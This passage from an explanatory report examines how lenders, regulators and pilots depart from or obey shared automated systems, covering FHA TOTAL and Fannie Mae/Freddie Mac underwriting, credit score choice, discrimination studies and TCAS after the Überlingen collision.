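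Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, because an auditor can examine it once and a correction reaches everyone. However, an audit that combines results across positions can miss gaps within individual ones. Researchers from pymetrics had combined all applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately and found such a gap against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test.

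### Three ways to restore a second opinion

Institutions could keep a shared model and add a human override, a second model or some randomness near the cut-off. An override lets a person consider facts the model never received. If underwriters at each of the five lenders independently approved half of the sound applicants whom the shared model rejected, the share of sound applicants rejected by all five would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 320. If they approved only a tenth, the share would fall only to 1 in 17.

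But people can also make the same mistakes. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did. Underwriters who have all seen the same low score may be even less independent of one another, because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output.

A second model is cheap enough to run on every case, but it may add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026)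 found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. Pairing a model that tended not to commit to an answer with one that committed more readily worked better.

Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones serving as judges. This raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, but the three best judges reached 93.3% on their own. It may therefore be more useful to send a case to a person when models disagree than to let the models vote. A second model that reads the same form will also miss whatever the form leaves out.

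Randomizing decisions requires less information. Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models of about equal accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. A simpler version gives applicants just below the cut-off a chance of approval. If five lenders each independently approved one in five of these applicants, about two thirds of the applicants would get at least one loan. The lenders would also learn whether such applicants repay, which they can't learn about people they refuse.

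Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness calls for a lottery when some applicants have stronger claims than others. Their objection is weaker near the cut-off, where the model can barely distinguish between applicants. The greater problem with a lottery is that it doesn't help a qualified applicant whom the model scores far too low. A lottery also suits a market better than a single public programme, where an applicant gets only one draw and two people with the same needs could receive different care.

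### How US regulators undid a required rating

The United States has already tried to remove one required output, the credit rating, from much of its financial system. Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. For many years, regulations used the grades of officially recognised agencies to set investment standards and bank capital requirements, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Replacing Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016). Many highly rated securities then lost much of their value in the crisis of 2007–09, and having several agencies issue ratings had not prevented this common failure.

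Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to review their rules within a year. They had to remove any requirement to rely on credit ratings and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness each found appropriate, according to *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* from the OCC, which supervises national banks. Regulators had rewritten most of the affected rules by 2016, but the Securities and Exchange Commission was still replacing ratings in one of its trading rules in June 2023.

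The Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016) describes what replaced the ratings. Some regulators wrote their own definitions of creditworthiness, some required regulatory models, and some hired other outside firms to set credit standards. Each approach has its own difficulties, according to the office. A definition requires the institution to judge creditworthiness itself, an approach described by the title of Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*. CU Times (2014) reported that credit unions, for example, could no longer rely only on ratings and had to keep checking the securities they held.

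The other replacements can make firms depend on one source of error again. The standard that the commission adopted in 2023 relies on credit risk models, according to a statement by Commissioner Lizarraga (2023). If most firms bought the same model, they would share its errors. Similarly, even without a single required score, mortgage lenders can all choose the same one.

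## How do lenders depart from a required credit score?

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, accepted credit scores from only one model, Classic FICO. *Credit Scores* (2026), from the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), describes how lenders gained a choice of two models. But a lender that thinks an applicant's score is inaccurate still cannot replace it with its own number. It has to correct the data, change the loan or move the application to a human underwriter.

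### From the credit report to the sale of the loan

A mortgage application starts with a credit report that combines the files of three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each file comes with a score that sums up how the borrower has handled debt. The lender enters the report, the borrower's income and savings, and details of the property into an automated underwriting system, which uses them to recommend how to proceed. Fannie Mae's system is called Desktop Underwriter (DU), and Freddie Mac's is Loan Product Advisor.

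Lenders usually sell the loans they make, which frees the money for the next borrower. A lender with $10 million can make only 40 loans of $250,000 before it runs out of money, unless it sells some. FHA insures lenders against default, which makes the loans much easier to sell, but it does not buy them.

A lender may generally ignore a score when it lends its own money and keeps the loan. If it plans to sell the loan, the buyer's conditions are almost as binding as law. The lender has to keep a loan that lacks the required score, and the buyer can demand that it buy back a loan later found to have violated the conditions.

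A loan buyer can require a credit score without basing approval on it. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), lenders must request scores from all three bureaus and deliver a representative score with the loan, and the score affects the fees Fannie Mae charges. But DU analyses the credit report itself and has no minimum score. Fannie Mae dropped its minimum of 620 for new DU applications in November 2025 (National Mortgage News, *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*). A borrower with a score of 610 can therefore get DU's approval but pay more for the loan. To help a borrower whom DU turns down, a lender has to depart from DU's recommendation, and a better score may not be enough.

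### A scorecard that may not reject anyone

Before FHA had its own TOTAL scorecard, lenders ran FHA applications through Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems, whose algorithms FHA could not see. HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003), the rule governing its launch, describes TOTAL as an equation that runs inside a lender's underwriting system and predicts default. HUD wanted lenders to use the same scorecard for all FHA applicants, and planned to withdraw its approval of two private ones.

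In 2003, lenders could choose whether to use TOTAL. HUD now requires it for all ordinary (non-reverse) mortgages except streamline refinances, which replace an existing FHA loan with less paperwork, and assumptions, in which a buyer takes over the seller's mortgage.

TOTAL returns "Accept" or "Refer". After an Accept, FHA will insure the loan without a manual review of the borrower's credit, unless the file contains something that requires a downgrade. After a Refer, the application must go to a Direct Endorsement underwriter, whom FHA allows to approve loans for insurance on the lender's behalf.

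Besides the ban on rejecting anyone because of TOTAL's result, the 2003 rule bars lenders from using the scorecard to steer borrowers towards other products, so a lender can't avoid the manual review by moving referred borrowers to another product. An Accept is not final approval either. An older FHA user guide, since replaced by HUD's Handbook 4000.1, told lenders to verify the data, check FHA's other eligibility rules and have an underwriter review the property appraisal.

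HUD's Handbook 4000.1 requires lenders to manually downgrade an Accept to a Refer if, for example, the borrower came out of bankruptcy less than two years ago, lost a home to foreclosure less than three years ago, or disputes $1,000 or more in negative credit accounts. Lenders must also downgrade an Accept if the file contains information that TOTAL cannot evaluate. Someone who can act on that information therefore sees it whether TOTAL returned an Accept or a Refer, unlike the notes of Australia's aged care assessors.

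A downgrade makes the loan more work but does not reject the borrower. FHA's old guide limited most of its paperwork reductions to loans that TOTAL accepted. It also let lenders put TOTAL's identification number on an accepted loan's credit documents instead of the underwriter's. For a referred loan, an underwriter must personally certify that they reviewed the credit application. If that loan defaults, the file shows who approved it, so a cautious underwriter has a reason to prefer accepted loans.

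### One referred application

In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $6,000 a month before tax and has a credit score of 640. The house she wants would cost her $2,160 a month, including property tax and insurance, and she pays another $600 a month on a car and a student loan. TOTAL returns a Refer.

The underwriter first checks the data, because a wrong income or someone else's debt may explain the result. Correcting the error and running TOTAL again might produce an Accept. Her data are right, so the underwriter reads her payment history. Under Handbook 4000.1, an underwriter may treat a payment history as acceptable if the borrower has paid her housing costs and instalment loans on time for a year and has had at most two payments 30 days late in the past two years. She meets both conditions.

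Her housing payment would take 36% of her income, and all her debts together would take 46%. The handbook's basic limits are 31% and 43%. Borrowers with a score of at least 580 can go up to 37% and 47% with one compensating factor (documented evidence that they can carry the extra debt), or 40% and 50% with two.

One compensating factor is savings of at least three monthly mortgage payments after the purchase. She would need $6,480 but will have $4,000. Another is an increase in monthly housing costs of no more than $100 or 5%, whichever is less. Her rent is $2,080, so 5% is $104 and the $100 limit applies. Her payment would rise by $80, and she has paid her rent on time. The underwriter records this factor and can approve the loan.

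The underwriter did not have to show that TOTAL was wrong, but manual underwriting has its own fixed limits. If the borrower had none of the listed compensating factors, the underwriter could not approve the loan at these ratios, however reliable she seemed. The credit score also still matters, because below 580 the handbook does not let compensating factors raise the basic limits.

The woman also needs a lender that offers manual underwriting on FHA's terms. Lenders can add stricter conditions, known as overlays. FCM TPO's *FHA Overlays* (2026) lists one lender's conditions for manually underwritten loans, including a score of at least 620. A borrower above the 31% and 43% limits must also have three months' payments in reserve, from her own savings. With $4,000, the woman would not qualify there, although FHA would insure her loan. She can try another lender, but that helps only if it has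 not added the same condition.

### Manual underwriting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

DU's version of a Refer is "Refer with Caution". If a loan receives this result based on accurate data, the lender cannot sell it to Fannie Mae as a DU loan, according to *B3-2-07* (Fannie Mae, 2015). The lender may still be able to underwrite the loan manually and sell it that way, if the loan type allows it.

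Under Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), lenders are fully responsible for assessing the risk of manually underwritten loans, but Desktop Underwriter (DU) is the standard by which Fannie Mae assesses every mortgage it buys. A lender can therefore reach a different conclusion from DU about a loan, but Fannie Mae will still judge that loan by DU.

The credit score also matters more in manual underwriting. DU has no minimum score, but a manually underwritten loan generally needs at least 620 if the interest rate is fixed and 640 if it is adjustable. A borrower with a score of 610 whom DU refers may therefore not qualify for manual underwriting. Borrowers without any score can qualify under separate rules, as can some borrowers with low scores in Fannie Mae's HomeReady programme. Fannie Mae will align the minimums for fixed and adjustable loans sold from 22 February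 2027, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*.

Freddie Mac calls its equivalent result "Caution". Its *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023) warns lenders that such loans are unlikely to be acceptable, then explains how to argue that one should be accepted. To show that the borrower can afford the loan, the lender must use information that Loan Product Advisor has not already considered, such as verified income left out of the original submission or savings on energy bills from an efficient house. The borrower's total debts also must not exceed 45% of income.

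FHA is more lenient here. TOTAL already considers a borrower's savings, but an FHA underwriter can consider them again as a compensating factor and give them more weight. Freddie Mac's rule makes sense if the model weighs its inputs well and errs mainly because it lacks some fact. But if the model gives savings too little weight, a Freddie Mac underwriter can't use them to correct the error.

Freddie Mac also sets strict waiting periods for borrowers with past credit trouble. After a foreclosure, a borrower must wait three years if the cause was an isolated event beyond their control, and seven years if it was financial mismanagement. A borrower who lost a home after an illness needs third-party documents to prove what happened. Without them, the lender must treat the foreclosure as mismanagement, even if it believes the borrower.

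It is often easier for lenders to change the application until the system accepts it. Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024) gives an example in which the system reports that adding $25,100 to the down payment might turn a Caution into an Accept. The lender can also submit bank account data that show regular rent payments or a positive cash flow. Adding rent payments is a form of input correction, because it gives the model more information about the same borrower. A larger down payment changes the loan itself, which can help a borrower who can afford another $25,100 but doesn't help one who thinks the model misjudged the original loan.

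Some lenders do not offer manual underwriting. Freddie Mac allows departures from its model, but for one group of Freddie Mac loans, the product summary of UHM, a mortgage lender, rules out manual underwriting and requires an Accept from the model.

### Overrides above and below the cut-off

A bank that keeps its loans, as many do with credit cards and car loans, can set its own cut-off score and decide when staff may depart from it. In a low-side override, staff approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off. In a high-side override, they reject one who scored above it.

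Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 score above the cut-off and 300 below. The bank rejects 35 of the high scorers, a high-side override rate of 5%, and approves 30 of the low scorers, a low-side override rate of 10%. The overall override rate of 6.5% does not show that staff depart from the model twice as often for low scorers.

Approving people below the cut-off is easier to check than rejecting people above it. The bank can follow the 30 low scorers it approved and see whether they repay about as well as people just above the cut-off. If they do, the staff probably know something the score doesn't reflect. But the bank never learns whether the 35 people it rejected would have repaid, so a habit of turning down good customers can go unnoticed for years.

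Supervisors have long treated overrides as evidence about the model as well as the staff. In the 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they perform. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often means that the model needs rebuilding. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may be good or the staff may have stopped questioning it.

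### The risk of discrimination

Lenders apply a cut-off score to every applicant, but they override it only when someone notices a reason to. A loan officer may ask one applicant about a late payment, learn about a hospital stay and approve the loan, but may never ask another applicant with the same record. If the officer asks white applicants more often than Black applicants, the bank is discriminating, even if every approval has a convincing explanation on file. US examiners' fair lending procedures therefore list unclear guidance on exceptions, including credit score overrides, as a warning sign.

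In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo studied discrimination in mortgage approvals. They used confidential data on applications from 2018 and 2019, which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The records include each applicant's race and credit score, the size of the loan relative to income and property value, the automated system's recommendation and the lender's decision. The economists could therefore compare the human lenders' decisions with the recommendations of a system that doesn't see race.

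On average, minority applicants had lower credit scores and larger loans relative to the property's value, and the automated systems approved them less often. These differences explained most of the gap in denials. Among applicants who looked alike in the data, lenders still denied minority applicants about 1 to 2 percentage points more often than white applicants.

To find out whether that remainder was discrimination, the economists ran the same comparison on the automated recommendations. Those also differed between groups among otherwise similar applicants. Since race isn't an input to the systems, the differences must have come from risk factors missing from the economists' data. Lenders see many of those factors too, so they probably explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 points. The economists concluded that unequal treatment had played a smaller role in recent denials than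 earlier research suggested. The best-known earlier study, of Boston applications from 1990, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

The finding is reassuring about lenders' discretion in this market, but a small average gap can hide a few lenders with large ones. Application data also leave out people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying. A system that ignores race can still put one group at a disadvantage through the factors it uses, so agreement with the system doesn't prove that a decision was fair. The results may not apply to car loans or small business loans, where no buyer imposes a common automated recommendation and staff may have more discretion.

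The law on such unintended disadvantages is changing. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has traditionally covered disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that part of the regulation. Without it, a borrower challenging a lender's override policy under the Act would have to prove unequal treatment, such as a loan officer applying different standards by race. That is hard to prove for someone who has seen only their own file. The proposal would not change the requirement to explain a rejection.

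### What a rejected borrower receives

Under Regulation B, a US lender that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must state the main reasons for the decision or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, such as too much debt for the applicant's income or a short credit history. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

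If a credit report contributed to the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score it used, the main factors that lowered that score, and the name of the bureau that supplied the report. The borrower can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

The notice to the woman whom TOTAL referred would have to give the underwriter's reasons, because a lender cannot reject her based on the Refer. If the reason were "insufficient savings," she would know what to work on, but not whether the underwriter considered her steady rent payments or whether another lender would have approved her under FHA's own rules.

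The rejection notice also doesn't give the applicant a right to a second decision. Some lenders have another underwriter review rejected applications, but Regulation B doesn't require it. European law can go further, since the EU's Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

Disputing a credit report resembles an appeal, but it can only correct the data used to calculate the score. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and can delete a debt that belongs to someone else. It cannot approve the loan, and the lender does not have to reopen the application. If the report is accurate but the model gives an old missed payment too much weight, the borrower has no error to dispute.

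A correction may come too late for someone who has agreed a date to buy a house. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-09, Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015), a lender with written evidence of a serious error should have the bureau correct the data and then run DU again. If there isn't time, the lender may underwrite the loan by hand, but it then loses a limited waiver that DU loans can receive, which shields it from some of Fannie Mae's claims if the loan later proves defective. A lender that can prove the error therefore still takes on more risk if the bureau doesn't correct it in time.

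### A choice between scores

Lenders gained a second credit score option in 2026. On 22 April, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company owned by the three credit bureaus. MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reported that the rollout would cover 21 approved lenders, and all others had to stay with Classic FICO. The limit had risen to 50 lenders by September, when FHFA's director abolished it, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* (2026). All approved lenders have been able to use the new score since 9 September, and Fannie Mae extended it to manually underwritten loans on 4 November.

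Many lenders are trying VantageScore, but fewer seem to rely on it alone. In September, 37% of new conventional applications in Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore, according to Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. National Mortgage Professional cites VantageScore's own figure that just over 9% of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitised between May and August had only a VantageScore.

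A third model, FICO 10T, has been approved since 2022, but lenders cannot yet use it for loans they sell to the two companies. Like VantageScore 4.0, it can factor in rent payments and changes in a borrower's debts over time. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports that FHFA tentatively plans a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO would be retired. HUD announced in April 2026 that FHA would permit both newer models, and *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reported that FHA was moving towards adopting FICO 10T in 2027.

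The choice of score can matter to a borrower near a threshold. The Mortgage Reports gives the made-up example of a borrower with a FICO score of 612 and a VantageScore of 628, at a lender that requires 620. The lender would turn down or refer the borrower if it used the FICO score, but could send the file to underwriting if it used the VantageScore.

But the lender has only swapped one model's output for another's, which is not an override. An override would let an underwriter approve the borrower at 612 because of something the score missed. Here nobody has to judge whether 628 describes the borrower better. If both scores were 612, having a choice of models would not help, even if the underwriter had excellent reasons to trust the borrower. For a loan that goes through DU, the choice may not change the recommendation, since DU does its own analysis of the credit report.

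FHFA lets the lender, not the borrower, choose the scoring model for each loan, as long as the lender uses the same model for every borrower on that loan. A lender might pick the higher score or the cheaper one. National Mortgage Professional reports that two of the bureaus cut the price of a VantageScore to about $1, far below FICO's. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned their fees across the models on 30 September, so a loan with a given score now carries the same fee under either model. A lender that sees both scores can still gain by delivering the higher one, because the fees depend on the score.

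FHFA's original plan, from 2022, would have required lenders to deliver both of the newer scores with each loan whenever they were available. A large gap between the two could have flagged a borrower for closer human attention. When the lender delivers only one score, the buyer can't see such a gap. Both models also draw on files from the same three bureaus, so a debt that belongs to someone else can lower both scores, and the borrower has to get the file corrected whichever score the lender picks.

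## Why must pilots obey one machine and stay free to overrule others?

Airline pilots have about half a minute to act when their collision avoidance system predicts that another aircraft will pass too close, whereas an underwriter who doubts a scorecard can spend days on the borrower's file. International rules require pilots to follow the system's instruction at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. Pilots can overrule most other automation on board much more freely, and can disconnect the autopilot whenever they choose.

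### How the system separates two aircraft

The system is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), though many rules use the general name ACAS. It relies on transponders, radios that answer a query with the aircraft's identity and altitude. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the TCAS computer queries nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one reaches its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain, warning the crew to look out and get ready, and a resolution advisory (RA) at 35 seconds. A basic climb or descend RA calls for 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS never tells pilots to turn.

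If both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The first computer to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which must choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identity codes determines which one switches.

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height when both crews receive an RA, 35 seconds before they would meet. Each crew takes five seconds to react, then one climbs and the other descends, building up to 1,500 feet per minute. Each aircraft moves about 700 feet, so they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one crew ignores its RA and stays level, the gap shrinks to 700 feet. If that crew moves in the same direction as the other, at the same rate, the gap is zero, even though the other crew followed its RA correctly. A pilot who departs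 from an RA therefore also makes the people in the other aircraft less safe.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed near Lake Constance, and both were at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was on duty for the whole area, and he kept having to move to a second radar monitor ten feet away to handle a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert. It had also disabled his telephone line, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger called three times but couldn't reach him.

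According to the FAA's timeline, TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits at 21:34:42 UTC. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend, and at 21:34:54 the instructor in command called for the descent. At 21:34:56, TCAS issued resolution advisories, "climb" for the Tupolev and "descend" for the Boeing. The Boeing's crew disconnected the autopilot and descended. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the commander answered that the controller "is guiding us down".

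The controller repeated his instruction at 21:35:03. Ten seconds later he told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was at their two o'clock, to the right, but the Boeing was coming from the left. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent at 21:35:19, when the controller was already busy at the other monitor. By then the Boeing's TCAS had issued a command to descend faster, and at 21:35:24 the Tupolev's issued a command to climb faster. The Tupolev's copilot said again that the command was to climb. At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

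The Tupolev's crew had reasons to trust the controller. He had spoken first, he sounded certain, and their manual called the correct execution of controllers' instructions "the most important tool". The manufacturer's guide to the TCAS unit described it as a backup to air traffic control, but also stressed following an RA even when a controller's instruction conflicted with it. The Boeing operator's manual drew on FAA guidance, which the German investigators considered clear. They concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had been taught.

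The rules in 2002 were therefore open to differing interpretations. The investigators blamed the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its RA, but also the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common standards. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) quotes them as calling those rules and the national ones based on them "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The United States had already settled part of the question when the FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) put into regulation a policy that let pilots depart from a controller's clearance to follow an RA. But coordination depends on a duty to obey TCAS, which is stronger than permission to disobey a controller.

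The conflict could easily arise again. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published the same month by EUROCONTROL, the body that coordinates European air traffic management, described a controller who was busy with a different conflict and told a Boeing 737 to descend. Seconds later, the oncoming aircraft received a TCAS instruction to descend too. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, pilots should trust TCAS first because a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

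On 1 October 2002 the German investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow RAs even against a controller's instruction. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. According to Johnson, the investigators asked for further clarification in May 2004 and recommended that RAs appear on controllers' screens. The Zurich controller had no such display, so he could not see that his instruction contradicted an RA.

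### The rule and its exceptions

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives the European rule as retained in British law, which closely follows ICAO's wording. Pilots must follow an RA immediately "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft", and must do so "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. They must also "not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA", and this ban has no exception. A crew that receives "climb" may therefore override it by staying level if climbing would be dangerous, but it may not descend. The ban protects the other aircraft, whose crew has probably received "descend".

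In practice, the main exceptions to following an RA arise when another warning takes priority. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association, IATA, puts responses to stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings ahead of an RA. TCAS may not detect that a descent leads into a hillside, but another system on the aircraft does. The pilot then mainly has to apply a known order of priority, which takes less time than weighing up the whole situation.

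In Europe, pilots must follow a resolution advisory (RA) even when they can see the other aircraft. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, warned that some crews might read their manuals as permission to disregard an RA because of what they could see. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots' federation IFALPA pointed out that the aircraft a crew sees may not be the one that triggered the RA.

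US regulations put more weight on the captain's discretion. The eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* lets pilots deviate from a clearance without an amended one only in an emergency or in response to an RA. The section permits pilots to follow an RA but does not require them to. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the captain is the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives airlines an acceptable way to meet the agency's requirements, but not the only one.

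European law also leaves the final responsibility with the captain. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* preserves the captain's duty to take whatever action "will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on resolution advisories (RAs). This duty is hard to reconcile fully with an absolute ban on manoeuvring against an RA. A captain who broke the ban and saved the aircraft could presumably rely on SERA.3201.

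Pilots can act first and report afterwards. A US captain who departs from a clearance in an emergency or because of an RA must notify air traffic control as soon as possible, and one who used emergency authority to break a rule must send the FAA a written report if asked. A New Jersey judge who departs from the recommendation must explain why in the release order itself. Reporting later lets others check the pilot's decision without making the pilot hesitate during the emergency.

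Under the European rule, once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". During that time, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

### How often pilots follow the instruction

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines whether crews follow RAs. When an RA appears, the transponder can send a message about it to radar stations on the ground. The researchers, who work for EUROCONTROL, collected these messages over 12 months in the busy airspace of western and central Europe and compared each RA with the aircraft's vertical speed afterwards. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 first RAs, or about one for every 7,000 hours. At that rate,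 a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years.

They left out RAs shorter than eight seconds, which give a pilot little chance to respond, and could not assess another 144 because the radar messages did not include the required vertical speed. They judged the rest by two methods. Under Method A, a pilot complies if the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B allows five seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration, so a pilot who is still changing speed, but as fast as the standard expects, also counts as complying.

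| Method and time after the RA | Followed | Too weak or no response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| A, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| A, 16 seconds | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| B, 8 seconds | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| B, 12 seconds | 54% | 34% | 1% | 11% |

Method A's result at eight seconds, with a third of RAs flown in the opposite direction, mostly reflects slow responses to one kind of RA rather than refusals to obey. About 90% of the "opposite" cases were responses to "level off", which TCAS often issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the RA is issued would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after a five-second reaction and three seconds of normal acceleration. The pilot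 would have done what the standard expects, but the RA could not count as followed under Method A. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that Method A counts too many responses as opposite.

The later results also cover only RAs that were still in force. Of the 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, 813 were still in force at 16 seconds. Extra time to respond probably explains most of the improvement, but some of it may reflect differences in which encounters remained.

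The results for "climb" and "descend" are harder to excuse. Even under Method B, pilots were following only 85 of these 270 RAs after eight seconds. In another 27%, the aircraft had not responded or had moved the wrong way. These responses look most like deliberate refusals, but radar data can't show whether a captain had a good reason or was startled or distracted, and the study did not investigate why. Pilots also failed to follow RAs at high altitude, which counts against the common belief that they disobey mainly because they can see the other aircraft.

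Disobedience seems to reduce the distance between aircraft. Among close encounters with a "descend" RA, the vertical gap at the closest point averaged 407 feet when pilots followed it, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they went the opposite way, as judged by Method A. But these averages come from four, twelve and two cases respectively. For one type of "level off" RA, the gaps were widest when crews did the opposite, probably because they levelled off late but still at their assigned altitude. Radar that updates every four seconds also adds error, and Michalski and Drozdowski say the study is not well suited to measuring the effect on safety directly.

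The data also limit the argument from coordination, because both aircraft received an RA in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters, or about one in six. In the others, a crew that disobeyed was not contradicting an instruction to another crew. But pilots have no time to find out which kind of encounter they are in, so a single rule for all encounters makes sense.

Aircraft flight recorders could give better measurements than radar. IATA planned to add compliance indicators based on Method B to its data service for airlines in 2025, and EUROCONTROL published a guide to its *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool* (2025) in March of that year. With either one, an airline can examine its own crews' responses and then ask the pilots why they departed from an RA.

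### Letting the autopilot obey

When people often fail to follow a rule, making it easier to follow can help. After the Überlingen collision, Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory (RA), according to its *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). Without this function, the pilot must disconnect the autopilot and steer by hand into the green zone on the vertical speed display.

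The function arms at the traffic advisory and engages at the RA. SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* explains that the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds. For a climb or descent, the autopilot aims for 200 feet per minute more than the RA requires, so the crew can more easily check that the aircraft is responding. When the danger has passed, the autopilot guides the aircraft back towards the selected altitude. A European validation exercise found significant additional safety benefits from automatic responses that start within four seconds, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which develops air traffic technology.

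The pilots can take over at any time, and IATA and EUROCONTROL say they must do so if the autopilot does not maintain the required vertical speed. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, IFALPA also says it wants crews to be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand. With the autopilot flying the RA, crews no longer have to act to follow it and must now act deliberately to depart from it.

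Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of RAs across more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. In the other 9%, crews may have followed the instruction by hand rather than overridden it. The figure comes from the manufacturer and shows how often crews let the autopilot respond, not whether the aircraft stayed far enough apart. Adoption was slow on older aircraft. The autopilot function was active on just over 30% of the A320 family and A330 fleet, although many of the others had the necessary equipment and only needed activation.

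TCAS does not account for an aircraft's plan to level off at its assigned altitude, so it may predict a collision that the level-off would avoid. To try to avoid some of these unnecessary RAs, Airbus added a second function that slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory, which can prevent the RA. Fewer unnecessary RAs should also give pilots less reason to doubt genuine ones.

### Machines that pilots may overrule

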